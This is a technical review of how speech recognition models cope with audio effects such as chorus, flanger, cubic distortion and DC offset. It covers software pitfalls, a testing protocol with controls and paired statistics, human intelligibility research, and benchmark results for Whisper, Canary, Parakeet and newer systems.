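The toolbox distorts the loud tone more than torchaudio does, but the quiet tone only a tenth as much, so which is the harder test depends on how loud the recordings are. Effects with the same name can use different formulas, even in software related to SoX. Tensi's *SoX Plugins JSFX Documentation* describes the overdrive in his SoX-based plug-ins as a simple tanh distortion, while torchaudio's overdrive uses a cubic. Conversely, torchaudio's "contrast" effect, which is meant to make music sound louder, is exactly one pass of the toolbox's saturation when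 the contrast amount is zero.

Flanger settings can mislead in a different way. PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.flanger* page gives the strength of the delayed copy ("width") in decibels, but the code divides the number by 100 and treats it as a percentage, as the SoX manual does. Someone who sets the width to 0, expecting a copy as strong as the original (0 dB), gets an unchanged recording. The comparable setting in the smaller library diffFx-pytorch is a mix from 0 to 1. According to *Source code for diffFx_pytorch.processors.modulation.flanger*, a mix of 1 leaves only the delayed sound. That removes the comb filter, whereas the highest width in SoX makes it as deep as possible.

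In PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.functional.filtering*, the DC shift function has an optional limiter that overwrites the input audio. A script that shifts a recording with the limiter on and then compares scores for the original and shifted versions would score the shifted one twice and find no difference. The limiter also handles loud samples poorly. With a shift of 0.1 and a limiter gain of 0.05, a sample of 0.94 becomes 1.0, but a louder sample of 0.96 becomes 0.95. It is better to leave the limiter off and lower the recording's volume before shifting it.

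### A protocol

The order below matters, because some steps undo others.

1. **Fix the settings.** Record every parameter, its unit and the software version, and vary only one parameter per severity scale. Save the processed files and give the same ones to every model. SoX can add dither when it writes 16-bit files, and this noise changes from run to run unless the user sets the option -R.
2. **Prepare the recordings.** Subtract each recording's mean, then bring all recordings to the same average speech level. Otherwise a cubic distorts loud speakers more, and the recordings' own offsets add to the one under test.
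3. **Leave room for the tail.** Add silence to the end of every recording before processing it, at least as long as the longest delay. For the strongest chorus in *Speech Robust Bench* that is 102 milliseconds, and a flanger with feedback may need more.
4. **Randomise the starting phase of the oscillator,** the slow wave that moves the delay. Keep the random number with the file.
5. **Apply one effect,** in floating point, and check for clipping before saving. Looking for samples beyond ±1 isn't enough with torchaudio, whose flanger, overdrive and DC shift all cut the output off at ±1. A run of samples at exactly 1 or −1 is the sign to look for.
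6. **Match the loudness** of the output to that of the clean recording by multiplying the whole file by one number. For a DC offset, measure both levels with the mean removed. If the louder file would clip, turn both versions down equally.
7. **Align the files.** Send a single click through the same software to measure any constant delay, remove that delay, and trim both versions to the same length.
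8. **Combine effects only after testing each alone.** If one of them is a distortion, test both orders.

The clean recording should go through the same resampling and file format as the processed one. It also helps to run the software with the effect at zero strength, for example with the flanger's width set to zero. Any change in the model's answers then comes from the processing chain, not the flanger.

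At its default settings, torchaudio's flanger always starts with a delay of zero, and the delay after $t$ seconds is $1-\cos(\pi t)$ milliseconds. In audio sampled at 16 kHz, this produces no notch for the first 0.11 seconds. The lowest notch falls to 1,000 Hz after a third of a second and 250 Hz after one second, and the delay returns to zero at two seconds. Every file gets this same sweep. If most recordings start with a short word such as "the", that word is always among the least affected, and adding more recordings doesn't average this out.

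Torchaudio has no setting for the starting phase of a mono file. Its "phase" parameter only shifts later channels relative to the first. A tester can copy the recording into two channels, set this parameter to a random percentage and keep the second channel. In any program, a tester can instead add a random amount of silence before the recording, apply the effect and then cut the same amount from the start. The silence should range up to a full cycle, which is two seconds here. For the *Speech Robust Bench* chorus, a full cycle is 20 seconds, because its two copies move at 0.25 and 0.4 Hz.

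### A scale that starts low enough

The following levels for a first experiment run from barely noticeable to strong. Chorus and flanger can each use a single delayed copy at the same strengths, with a delay of around 40 milliseconds for chorus and one that sweeps between 1 and 5 milliseconds for flanger. Any difference between their results then comes from the delay and its movement.

| Level | Strength of the copy | Flanger: peak to notch | Cubic: amplitude reaching the curve | Cubic: THD | DC offset |
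|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 dB | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 5.4 dB | 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 12 dB | 1 | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 26 dB | 2 | 28.8% | 0.1 |

The cubic distortion function here is Smith's version, whose output stays constant for inputs beyond ±1. The whole collection should use the same gain, chosen so that typical speech peaks reach the amplitude in the table. Levels are not comparable across effects. Level-3 chorus is not necessarily as hard as level-3 distortion, so a model that fails more often on one of them is not necessarily more sensitive to that effect.

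Chorus detuning needs its own scale. When a 0.5 Hz sine wave varies the delay, depths of ±2, ±5 and ±10 milliseconds detune the delayed copy by at most about 11, 27 and 54 cents, without changing its average delay or strength.

### Controls

Chorus adds delayed copies of the signal and varies their delays over time. A control with the same copies at constant delays separates these two changes. SoX's echo effect can produce this control from the same delays and strengths, although the gain conventions need checking by passing a click through both effects. If the control causes as many errors as the chorus, the errors don't come from the varying delays.

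There is good reason to suspect that delayed copies alone could cause errors, even when their delays are fixed. Mauch and Ewert's live-recording chain adds such copies, as the reflections of a large hall, and they tested it on two beat trackers. The median F-measure fell from 0.92 to 0.65 for BeatRoot, which works from the starting points of individual notes, and from 0.94 to 0.77 for Davies's tracker, which uses a continuous curve of how likely a note is to start. Mauch and Ewert say the likely explanation is that early reflections look like extra notes. Reverberation isn't chorus, so these figures can't be used to predict a chorus score.

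Averaging results over several constant delays spread across a flanger's sweep, say 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 milliseconds, gives a better comparison than using one constant delay. A single delay is not a fair control because its notches might happen to hit or miss an important formant.

For distortion, the simplest control is a change in volume. The tester takes a distorted version without loudness matching, measures how many decibels louder or quieter it is than the original, and changes the clean recording by the same amount. If the model makes the same errors on both, the level caused them, not the harmonics. A stricter control also copies the way distortion evens out loud and quiet passages. About every 10 milliseconds, the software measures the level of the distorted speech and adjusts the clean speech to match, changing the volume smoothly between measurements. This reproduces the flattened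 loudness and louder pauses with almost none of the new harmonics.

A DC offset test needs four versions of each recording: the clean one and the offset one, each with and without mean removal. If mean removal eliminates the errors caused by the offset, the constant itself was responsible. If the errors remain, the offset has probably caused lasting damage, such as clipping. The clean recording with mean removal shows whether mean removal alone affects the model.

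### Comparing the same clips

Each processed clip has a clean version with the same words, speaker and background noise. Comparing a model's results on the two versions removes most of the variation between clips, which would otherwise hide small changes caused by the processing.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clips right when they are clean and 880 right after a chorus. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a drop of 2 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so chance could explain the drop. Now suppose the clip-by-clip results show that 30 clips went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. With $n$ clips, $b$ changes for the worse and $c$ for the better, the approximate interval is

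$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The accuracies are the same as before, but the interval no longer includes zero.

The confidence interval for word error rate (WER) needs a different calculation because one bad recording can contain many errors, and error rates tend to be similar across recordings of the same speaker. A bootstrap accounts for both. The tester randomly draws as many speakers as the original collection contains, with replacement, includes all their clean and processed recordings, and recalculates the rise in WER. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval will be unreliable with only five or ten speakers, however many sentences each of them read.

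Versions of the same clip with different starting phases belong together in each resampling draw, because treating them as separate clips makes the confidence interval too narrow. Testing four effects at four levels gives 16 comparisons. If there were no true difference in any of them, 95% intervals would still exclude zero in about one of the 16 on average. Choosing the main comparison before running the test avoids singling out that chance result afterwards.

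To compare two models, the tester can measure how much the effect increases each model's errors on the same clips, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two increases. If either model was trained on chorus or distortion, the test should use a different plug-in from the one used in training, because the model may have learned the quirks of that software.

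## What listeners still understand, and which effects real recordings contain

A model's errors on altered speech count against it only if people can still understand the words. No published listening test appears to use the exact chorus, flanger or cubic distortion settings used to test models. The closest experiments tested hard clipping and a single delayed copy of the speech, and listeners understood far more than you would expect from the sound quality.

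### Clipped speech

In the 1940s, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and his colleagues measured how much of a speech waveform they could clip off before listeners could no longer understand the words. *A Comparison of the Intelligibility of Compressed, Clipped, and Non-Limited Quiet* (Craiger, 1970) reviews these experiments. Trained listeners still understood 96% of single-syllable words after 20 dB of clipping, which limits the waveform to a tenth of its original peak and would give a full-scale tone a THD of 43%.

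In 1948 Licklider, Bindra and Pollack tested speech with up to 100 dB of peak clipping, in steps of 10 dB. One listener, who had heard a small set of words many times, scored close to 100% up to 20 dB and about 72% at 50 dB. Two others, who listened to harder material, scored up to 20 percentage points lower.

Licklider and Pollack also tried infinite clipping, which keeps only the sign of each sample and turns speech into a series of rectangular waves. Listeners understood between 50% and 90% of the words, depending on their skill and on how well they knew the list. In one experiment the score rose from 65% in the first tests to 93% in the last. A comparison between a model and people is therefore fairer if each listener hears each sentence only once, because repetition lets listeners rely partly on memory.

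Filtering the speech before infinite clipping made an enormous difference:

| Filter before the clipper | Words understood |
|---|---|
| 6 dB rise per octave | up to 95% |
| None | 50–90% |
| 6 dB fall per octave | as low as 15–24% |

Infinite clipping preserves only when the original wave crossed zero, which depends largely on its strongest component. In most vowels, that component belongs to the first formant. Boosting the signal by 6 dB per octave before clipping strengthens a second formant at 2,000 Hz by 12 dB relative to a first formant at 500 Hz. *The Influence of First and Second Formants on the Intelligibility* (1968) supports this explanation. Speech reduced to its second formant before infinite clipping was highly intelligible, while speech reduced to its first was almost impossible to understand. A tester who boosts the bass and then distorts heavily may therefore create files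 that people can't transcribe either.

Clipping can even make speech easier to understand. Vowels are much stronger than consonants, so clipping the vowel peaks leaves room to amplify the rest of the speech. In the equipment that Kryter and Stein studied, consonants used 35% of the available range without clipping and 95% with 24 dB of clipping. Kryter, Licklider and Stevens found that 24 dB of clipping improved intelligibility by as much as 50%, although their eight listeners called the result coarse, grainy and unnatural. The improvement came from a higher average level, so it would shrink in a test that matches loudness. It also requires speech that is clean before clipping. According to Craiger, studies of military communication systems found that clipping harms intelligibility when noise enters the system along with the voice.

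Distortion lowers perceived quality well before it makes speech hard to understand. In *The Effect of Nonlinear Distortion on the Perceived Quality*, Tan, Moore and Zacharov (2003) asked ten people with normal hearing to rate sounds from 1 (very distorted) to 10 (clean), with loudness held roughly constant. Speech that was hard-clipped 10% of the time scored about 3.5, and a jazz excerpt scored 3.1. Clipping by 20 dB affects far more than 10% of the samples in ordinary speech, yet Licklider's listeners missed only one word in 25.

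Soft clipping, in which the curve bends but never becomes flat, had only small effects on the ratings. Tan and colleagues also warn that THD is a poor guide to how distorted something sounds, because listeners can miss a new component that is close in frequency to a strong original one but clearly hear the same component when it is further away.

The cubic itself has been used in quality tests, but apparently not in tests of word recognition. *Audio Quality Perception of Hearing-Impaired Listeners in Complex Acoustic Environments* (Biberger and Ewert, 2025) applied $y=x-\alpha x^3$, with a flat part beyond the turning point, to a German sentence to imitate an overdriven loudspeaker. The two settings gave a THD of 22% and 31% at the speech peak. A cubic's THD can't exceed 11.1% before the turning point, so the loudest peaks must have reached the flat part.

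The 24 listeners, who had very mild or moderate hearing loss, judged whether they could hear the distortion and how good the speech sounded. When other sounds were playing, those with moderate loss needed more distortion before they noticed it.

The top level of the cubic scale proposed earlier has a THD of 28.8%, which lies between Biberger and Ewert's two settings. Since hard clipping at 43% leaves almost all words intelligible, clean speech should remain easy to follow at 28.8%. But the cubic and hard-clipping curves affect quiet passages differently, so a short listening test would be worthwhile.

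### Speech with a delayed copy

Chorus is closer to a room reflection than to clipping, and hearing researchers have studied reflections for decades. In *Effects of spatial and temporal integration of a single early reflection*, Warzybok, Rennies and colleagues (2013) mixed speech with one copy of itself, delayed by 10 to 200 milliseconds. Twelve young adults with normal hearing repeated five-word German sentences against steady noise. Each sentence was a random combination of a name, verb, number, adjective and object, so listeners couldn't guess words from context. A computer adjusted the speech level until the listener got half the words right. The signal-to-noise ratio at that point is the listener's threshold, and a lower threshold is better.

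The researchers kept the total speech level constant, so a copy as strong as the direct sound held half the energy. Listeners' threshold would rise by 3 dB if the copy did not help them, and by more if it interfered.

With speech and noise both in front of the listener, the threshold was −7.7 dB without a delay and did not change significantly for delays up to 50 milliseconds. It rose by less than 3 dB for delays up to 100 milliseconds, so listeners still got some benefit from the delayed copy. At 200 milliseconds the threshold had risen by 4.1 dB to −3.6 dB, which means the copy was making the speech harder to understand.

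A weaker copy, at 0.3 times the strength of the direct sound, gave thresholds similar to those for the stronger copy at delays up to 75 milliseconds and better ones at 100 and 200. It showed no sign of interference even at the longest delay. The chorus in *Speech Robust Bench* is close to this condition. It has two copies with moving delays instead of one with a fixed delay, but the delays move by only a few milliseconds, which is small compared with their length. Together, the copies carry 31% as much energy as the direct sound. If that energy neither helped listeners nor interfered, they would lose $10\log_{10}1.31\approx1.2$ dB. In a clean recording, where the voice is tens of decibels above the noise, they should miss hardly any words as a result.

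In a 1964 experiment with speech in quiet by Lochner and Burger, described by Warzybok and colleagues, adding an equally strong copy of the speech up to about 30 milliseconds late helped listeners as much as turning the speech up by 3 dB. The benefit disappeared when the delay reached about 95 milliseconds.

There is less evidence for flanger. Parizet and Polack found in 1992 that adding a copy of the speech delayed by 5 or 10 milliseconds improved understanding in noise, but by less than adding the same energy to the direct sound. Their delay was fixed, so the result covers a static comb filter but not one that sweeps through the formants, as a flanger's does.

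Young people with good hearing are also a demanding comparison for a model. Rennies, Warzybok and colleagues (2022), in *Spatio-temporal Integration of Speech Reflections in Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, tested 14 people with hearing loss, most of them over 70. Some were very poor at combining several delayed copies of speech. A model that does badly on chorus may do worse than young listeners in a laboratory but no worse than many people who would use it.

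### What PESQ and DNSMOS measure

Shah and colleagues score the damage from each perturbation by combining two automatic estimates of listeners' ratings. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) uses signal processing to compare the processed recording with the clean original. DNSMOS is a neural network that receives only the processed recording. Shah and colleagues rescaled each estimate to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, with higher scores meaning more damage.

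| Perturbation | PESQ | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Chorus, 30 ms | 63.7 | 29.8 |
| Chorus, 50 ms | 71.1 | 39.7 |
| Chorus, 70 ms | 74.2 | 47.1 |
| Chorus, 90 ms | 75.7 | 48.2 |
| Speech slowed to 87.5% of its speed | 85.7 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic voice reading the same text | 83.4 | 15.7 |
| White noise 30 dB below the speech | 42.2 | 70.3 |
| White noise as loud as the speech | 86.1 | 117.3 |

Every level of chorus does more damage than the benchmark's average when measured by PESQ, but less when measured by DNSMOS. The two columns have separate scales, so a 75.7 in one and a 48.2 in the other only show where chorus ranks among the perturbations on each measure.

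PESQ and DNSMOS probably disagree because only PESQ compares the speech with the original. PESQ can line up the direct sound with the clean recording, but the copies still add energy where the original had little or none, such as in the gap before a "t". DNSMOS scores the speech without a reference, and speech followed by faint copies resembles speech in a room with hard walls, which is common in recordings. Shah and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the results for slowed and synthetic speech fit it well, since both can sound clean while differing from the original at almost every moment.

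Those rows also show that PESQ doesn't measure intelligibility. It gives speech slowed by an eighth, which is easy to follow, almost the same score as speech mixed with equally loud white noise. DNSMOS doesn't track intelligibility either. Noise 30 dB below a voice hides hardly any words, but DNSMOS scores it worse than the strongest chorus. PESQ may also be unreliable for distortion. According to Tan and colleagues, as of 2003 nobody had assessed how well it predicts the damage from nonlinear loudspeakers and microphones.

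The benchmark's combined chorus scores, 39 to 56, are 6 to 8 points below the simple average of the two columns, so they must be calculated another way. Shah and colleagues divide error rates by estimated difficulty when they average over perturbations, so if PESQ exaggerates how hard a chorus is, the average gives too little weight to a model's mistakes on it.

### Which effects occur in practice

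Ordinary speech production seems to use none of the four effects on purpose. Zhang, Özer and Yamagishi (2026), in *VoxEffects*, built a dataset that imitates how engineers prepare speech for release. Its chain has six steps:

1. Denoising turns down background noise between words.
2. Compression reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages.
3. Equalisation changes the balance of bass and treble.
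4. De-essing softens harsh "s" sounds.
5. Reverberation adds the reflections of a room.
6. Limiting keeps peaks below a ceiling.

Each step has between two and seven settings, including "off", which makes 2,520 combinations. Zhang and colleagues chose mild to moderate settings, arguing that speech engineers rely on a few presets meant to improve quality, while music producers use more varied and creative effects. Their argument rests on expert judgment, not a count of the effects in real files, and they acknowledge that real workflows also use other orders and settings.

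Some of the six steps resemble the effects tested here. Reverberation consists of delayed copies of the sound, as chorus and flanger do, and compression flattens loudness, as overdrive does. But engineers adopted compression largely to avoid distortion. Craiger describes how broadcasters and recording companies began replacing clippers with automatic volume control in the early 1930s, although most hearing aids still clipped in 1970.

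Unintended distortion is much more common. All microphones, loudspeakers and amplifiers add some, as Tan and colleagues point out, but the amount varies widely. In the good headphones they used, the second harmonic was at least 70 dB below the tone, or at most about 0.03% of its amplitude. A small speaker at full volume can distort far more. To choose realistic settings for a particular phone, a tester has to measure that phone at several volumes.

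DC offset is also nearly universal and usually tiny. *Evaluation of the Average DC Offset Values*, a forensic study of small recorders, describes it as intrinsic to all electronics. It is normally too small to notice, according to Audacity's manual page *DC offset*. On the scale proposed earlier, 0.001 is therefore a more realistic test than 0.1, which represents a fault.

Comb filters also occur without an effects unit. Besides reflections, *On the Audibility of Comb Filter Distortions* lists several microphones picking up the same source and delays in digital processing as causes. These comb filters are mostly fixed or shift only when someone moves, so a fixed-delay control is closer to everyday recordings than the flanger it accompanies.

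It is unknown how often chorus and flanger appear in films, games and songs. Shah and colleagues say only that special effects may be prevalent in digital content. An automatic detector could search large collections for them, but this is hard if the effects are rare. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector by applying their six effects to unprocessed speech from an unfamiliar collection, and its best version averaged 86% accuracy per effect. If one file in 1,000 contained chorus, a detector with a 14% error rate on files with and without the effect would raise about 140 false alarms for every real case.

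### Whether a rare effect is worth testing

For someone choosing a transcription system, how often an effect occurs matters as much as how many errors it causes. If chorus occurs in one recording out of 500 and raises the word error rate there by 20 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 0.04 points, assuming all recordings have about the same number of words. A loudspeaker distortion that affects one recording in ten and adds 2 points there would raise the overall rate by 0.2 points, five times as much. A company that transcribes business calls therefore has little reason to choose a model by its chorus score, though the score might be useful for transcribing song lyrics or game dialogue.

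Rare effects are worth testing because they can reveal weaknesses that also cause failures in common conditions. A model that depends on the silence before a "t" may fail on chorus, which fills that silence, and may fail in an echoing kitchen for the same reason. People can understand speech in both cases, so the audio still contains enough information, and the failure points to the model's reliance on a fragile feature.

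This argument has a gap, because someone who wants to know how a model performs in kitchens can test it on recordings made in kitchens. Chorus is useful for diagnosis only if it predicts failures that tests with noise and room reflections miss. Researchers could check this by running many models on all three tests and seeing whether adding the chorus scores to the other two improves predictions of errors on ordinary recordings. If it doesn't, chorus still matters to people who transcribe processed voices, but it is a poor general test of robustness.

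## Transcription systems: controlled tests with chorus and distortion

*Speech Robust Bench* is the largest controlled test of transcription systems under chorus, but its published tables average chorus with ten other effects, so they show how models perform on altered voices in general and little about chorus alone. The evidence on distortion comes partly from the same benchmark, where large volume increases clip the recordings, and partly from a 2026 test of newer systems.

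### Recordings, effects and models

Shah and colleagues start from clean professional recordings. The English material is 5.4 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks with 40 speakers and 3.8 hours of TED talks from the TEDLIUM collection with 16 speakers. The Spanish material is ten hours of audiobooks with 20 speakers. They apply each digital effect to all the recordings at four severity levels. The benchmark has 114 test conditions, which also cover background noise, room reflections, synthetic voices and adversarial attacks. Models also transcribe real recordings of meetings, dinner parties and people with accents.

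The special-effects category contains eleven effects: chorus, phaser, tremolo (a regular wobble in volume), bass boost, treble boost, and increases and decreases in tempo, speed and pitch. Chorus accounts for four of the category's 44 combinations of effect and level. The benchmark contains no flanger, cubic distortion or DC offset.

The English models range in size from Whisper tiny, with 39 million parameters, to Whisper large-v2, with 1,550 million. Their training audio ranges from 960 hours to the 680,000 hours used for Whisper. The newest are Parakeet and Canary, two Nvidia model families from early 2024.

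Shah and colleagues remove punctuation and convert all text to lower case before counting errors. Writing "20" where the reference has "twenty" still counts as an error. Such mismatches raise a model's WER on clean speech, but they have little effect on the increase in WER from clean to altered speech, as long as the model formats both transcripts the same way.

### The special-effects scores

Before averaging over several conditions, Shah and colleagues divide each rise in WER by the estimated damage to speech quality. For example, Whisper large-v2's WER is 3.7 percentage points higher on accented speech than on LibriSpeech, and the accented recordings have a damage score of 33.1. Dividing 3.7 by 0.331 gives the published normalised score of 11.2.

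A normalised score therefore can't be read as percentage points. One extra error per hundred words counts as 2.5 under the mildest chorus, which has a damage score of 40, but as 8 under the mildest treble boost, which has a score of 12. The appendix has a table for each collection of recordings. The heading describes the columns in these tables as normalised too, but the accent figures show that they are plain rises in error rate.

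| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training audio (hours) | Clean WER, LibriSpeech | Rise, LibriSpeech | Rise, TED talks | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 680,000 | 3.9% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 680,000 | 3.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1,100 | 64,000 | 1.6% | 3.7 | – | 6.4 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 1,100 | 64,000 | 2.0% | 6.4 | – | 9.6 |
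| Canary 1B | 1,000 | 85,000 | 1.7% | 12.7 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 | 60,000 | 1.8% | 12.4 | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| HuBERT XL | 964 | 60,000 | 2.1% | 13.3 | 16.9 | 20.8 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 680,000 | 5.9% | 14.8 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 960 | 3.0% | 15.8 | 18.8 | 24.1 |

Whisper large-v2 loses the least accuracy, with Whisper medium close behind, but Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B makes slightly fewer errors on LibriSpeech with special effects. Whisper large-v2's WER rises by 1.6 points, from 3.9% on clean speech to an average of 5.5%, while Parakeet's rises by 3.7 points, from 1.6% to 5.3%. The total WER is the better guide for choosing a system for processed audio, though the rise is more useful for studying what a model depends on. Formatting may account for part of Whisper's higher WER on clean speech.

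The gap between Whisper large-v2 and Canary is similar in Spanish. Special effects add 4.0 points to Whisper's WER and 16.0 to Canary's, although Canary has a lower WER on the clean recordings (3.2% against 5.8%).

For Whisper large-v2, special effects are about as easy as white noise, which has a normalised score of 2.9, compared with 40.9 for distant microphones in real meetings and dinner parties. The models also rank differently under adversarial attacks tailored to each recording, which raise WER by 31 points for wav2vec 2.0 large, 54 for Whisper large-v2 and 69 for Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B.

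### How much of this comes from chorus

Shah and colleagues report results for individual effects only in charts, so neither the tables nor the text includes a number for chorus. That number can't be worked out from the category average either. If eleven effects raise Whisper's WER by 1.6 points on average, chorus could add nothing, or it could add almost 18 points while the other ten add nothing.

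Comparing the plain and normalised scores suggests which conditions caused the most errors. For wav2vec 2.0 large, the plain rise averages 17.3 points over the two English collections and the normalised score is 24.1, which implies that most of the extra errors came from conditions with damage scores around 70. For Canary, the figure is closer to 80. The four chorus levels score between 40 and 57, while large changes of speed and pitch score up to 84 and the strongest tremolo scores 100. Chorus was therefore probably not the main source of errors for either model. This estimate is approximate because the published damage scores don't exactly reproduce the benchmark's white-noise results.

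The comparison of Canary with the two largest Whisper models supports the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues looked at each special effect and room effect separately to find out why Canary did so much worse. They attribute the difference to echo, real room reflections, and changes of speed and pitch, and don't mention chorus. Echo is the effect in the benchmark most similar to chorus, since it also adds a delayed copy of the sound. But the copy in echo arrives at least 125 milliseconds late, long enough to overlap with the next syllable, so Canary's weakness to echo doesn't establish a weakness to chorus.

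Anyone can get the missing numbers by running the clean files and the four chorus versions through a model, because the altered LibriSpeech recordings are public. These files total 27 hours of audio. They could also show whether the second chorus copy arrives 40 to 100 milliseconds late, as the settings specify. When an altered file is compared with its original at many time shifts, the similarity peaks at the delay of each copy.

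### When gain becomes clipping

Shah and colleagues put volume increases in a separate category called audio processing. The four levels multiply the recording by 10, 20, 30 and 40, and they report using torchaudio's *Vol* function. According to PyTorch's source code, this function multiplies each sample and then limits the result to ±1, so the test applies hard clipping as well as a change in volume.

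For a recording that peaks at half of full scale, the first level of gain flattens everything that was above 0.1. The second level amounts to 20 dB of clipping and the fourth to 26 dB. At 20 dB, Licklider's trained listeners still understood 96% of single-syllable words. The PESQ damage scores support the reading that the gain clips the audio, since they range from 61 to 82 for gain, compared with 23 for clean speech. PESQ evens out the overall level first, so a change in volume alone should have little effect on the score.

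Whisper loses its lead in this category, where its large-v2 model has a normalised score of 12.7, behind Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B at 8.7 and ahead of Canary at 18.2. The smaller Whisper models do far worse. On LibriSpeech, the unnormalised rise is 6.9 points for large-v2, 19.1 for medium and 63.6 for base.

These figures can't be attributed to clipping alone, because the same category includes resampling and severe filtering. The strongest low-pass setting removes nearly everything above 500 Hz, including the second formant of most vowels, and people would struggle with that too. Shah and colleagues reported one result for gain itself in the first version of the study, from 2024. HuBERT large, a speech model from Facebook with 317 million parameters, had a lower error rate than Whisper large-v2 on speech with gain applied.

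Clipping may also affect the special-effects category. The strongest bass and treble boosts are 50 dB, which multiplies the amplitude of the boosted frequencies by more than 300. Unless the software turns the recording down to compensate, boosts this large cause clipping.

### Training data, size or architecture

OpenAI trained Whisper with almost no augmentation, so Shah and colleagues infer that its good special-effects scores are due to its training recordings, which may have included music and film soundtracks. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the models differ in many other ways.

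Size can't explain the gap between Whisper and Canary, because Whisper medium is smaller than Canary and its special-effects score on the benchmark (lower is better) is less than a quarter of Canary's. The amount of training audio could explain the gap, but not by itself. Whisper base was trained on the same 680,000 hours as Whisper medium, yet special effects damage its transcripts almost as much as those of wav2vec 2.0 large, which was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. Whisper base, with 74 million parameters, is apparently too small to take advantage of whatever useful examples the Whisper data contains.

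The whole Whisper family shows how steep this dependence on size is:

| Whisper model | Parameters (millions) | Clean WER, LibriSpeech | Rise under special effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 | 8.2% | 26.1 |
| base | 74 | 5.9% | 14.8 |
| small | 244 | 4.3% | 4.5 |
| medium | 769 | 3.9% | 2.1 |
| large-v2 | 1,550 | 3.9% | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement comes before 244 million parameters. Doubling the size from medium to large-v2 reduces the rise by only another half a point. Parakeet also improves with size. With the RNN-T design, the rise shrinks from 6.0 points at 600 million parameters to 3.7 at 1,100 million.

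Shah and colleagues point out that HuBERT is the exception. The XL version is three times the size of the large one, but its rise is 13.3 points on LibriSpeech, compared with 12.3 for the large version, and 16.9 on TED talks, compared with 16.2. Both versions were trained on 60,000 hours of speech, mainly audiobooks. One possible reason is that a larger model gains little when its training recordings all sound alike, but this pair is the benchmark's only evidence for that.

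Adding training data without adding parameters helps less. The self-trained version of wav2vec 2.0 large learned from over 60 times as much audio as the ordinary version, and the rise on LibriSpeech is 12.4 points instead of 15.8. A third version learned from slightly more audio, which was also more varied, but its rise is still 15.4 points. Across all the models Shah and colleagues plot, robustness correlates much more clearly with model size than with hours of training audio. Hours are a crude measure, though, because a thousand hours of film dialogue count the same as a thousand hours of audiobooks.

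Architecture also makes a difference. Parakeet comes in two designs, with the same sizes and the same 64,000 hours of training audio. The CTC version predicts the text from the sound at each moment without using its own earlier output. The RNN-T version also uses the words it has already produced, which could help it guess a damaged word. Its rise is smaller at both sizes, 6.0 points against 7.3 and 3.7 against 6.4. This comparison is better evidence than the benchmark's average for each architecture, because those averages also reflect differences in training data and model size. Most of the other CTC models were trained on audiobooks, and the sequence-to-sequence models, which write the transcript word by word from an encoding of the whole clip, range from Whisper tiny to Whisper large-v2.

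One result doesn't fit the soundtrack explanation well. In the 2024 version, HuBERT large had a lower error rate than Whisper large-v2 on phasing, a common effect in music, although HuBERT learned mainly from audiobooks. If exposure to produced audio explained the difference between models, Whisper should have done better. But that version compared total errors rather than increases over clean speech, and HuBERT large's error rate is already almost two points lower on clean LibriSpeech. The result also isn't firm evidence about flangers, whose notches are spaced differently.

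A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on equal amounts of audio, with music and soundtracks removed from one copy's training data. An easier option is to invent an effect that no producer uses and adjust it until it disturbs human listeners as much as chorus does. If Whisper's advantage over Canary comes from familiarity with produced audio, the advantage should be larger for chorus than for the invented effect.

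### Newer systems under heavy distortion

*Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer transcription systems and audio-language models, which combine a speech encoder with a large language model. Its benchmark has 3,500 artificially degraded clips and 1,500 real recordings in English and Mandarin. The seven basic conditions include "electronic distortion" but not chorus or flanger.

To simulate electronic distortion, they use a chain of three steps:

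1. Amplify the speech by 20 to 60 dB and pass it through an overdrive, then cut off anything beyond the valid range.
2. Remove the high frequencies, with a cutoff between 2,800 and 6,000 Hz.
3. Set the loudness to a low level.

The parameter names match Spotify's Pedalboard, so the curve is probably tanh. In that case, a full-scale tone has a THD of about 41% at the mildest setting and nearly 48% at the strongest, where it becomes almost a square wave. Even the mildest setting distorts the tone more than the top level of the cubic scale proposed earlier.

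A single severity value controls all three steps in the simulation used to build the training data, so the most distorted clips are also the most muffled and the quietest. If the test clips follow the same recipe, the results can't separate distortion from these other changes. Xie and colleagues also report total error rates without a clean version of the same clips. Their results on two standard collections of clean speech, LibriSpeech for English and AISHELL-1 for Mandarin, provide a rough baseline:

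| System | Clean English | Clean Mandarin | Real distortion | Simulated distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Mega-ASR | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.8% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

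The best systems transcribe even this heavily distorted speech almost perfectly. Kimi-Audio, an audio-language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gets fewer than 3% of words wrong. Licklider's listeners understood 50% to 90% of words after infinite clipping, but they heard isolated words, whereas a model can use the rest of the sentence.

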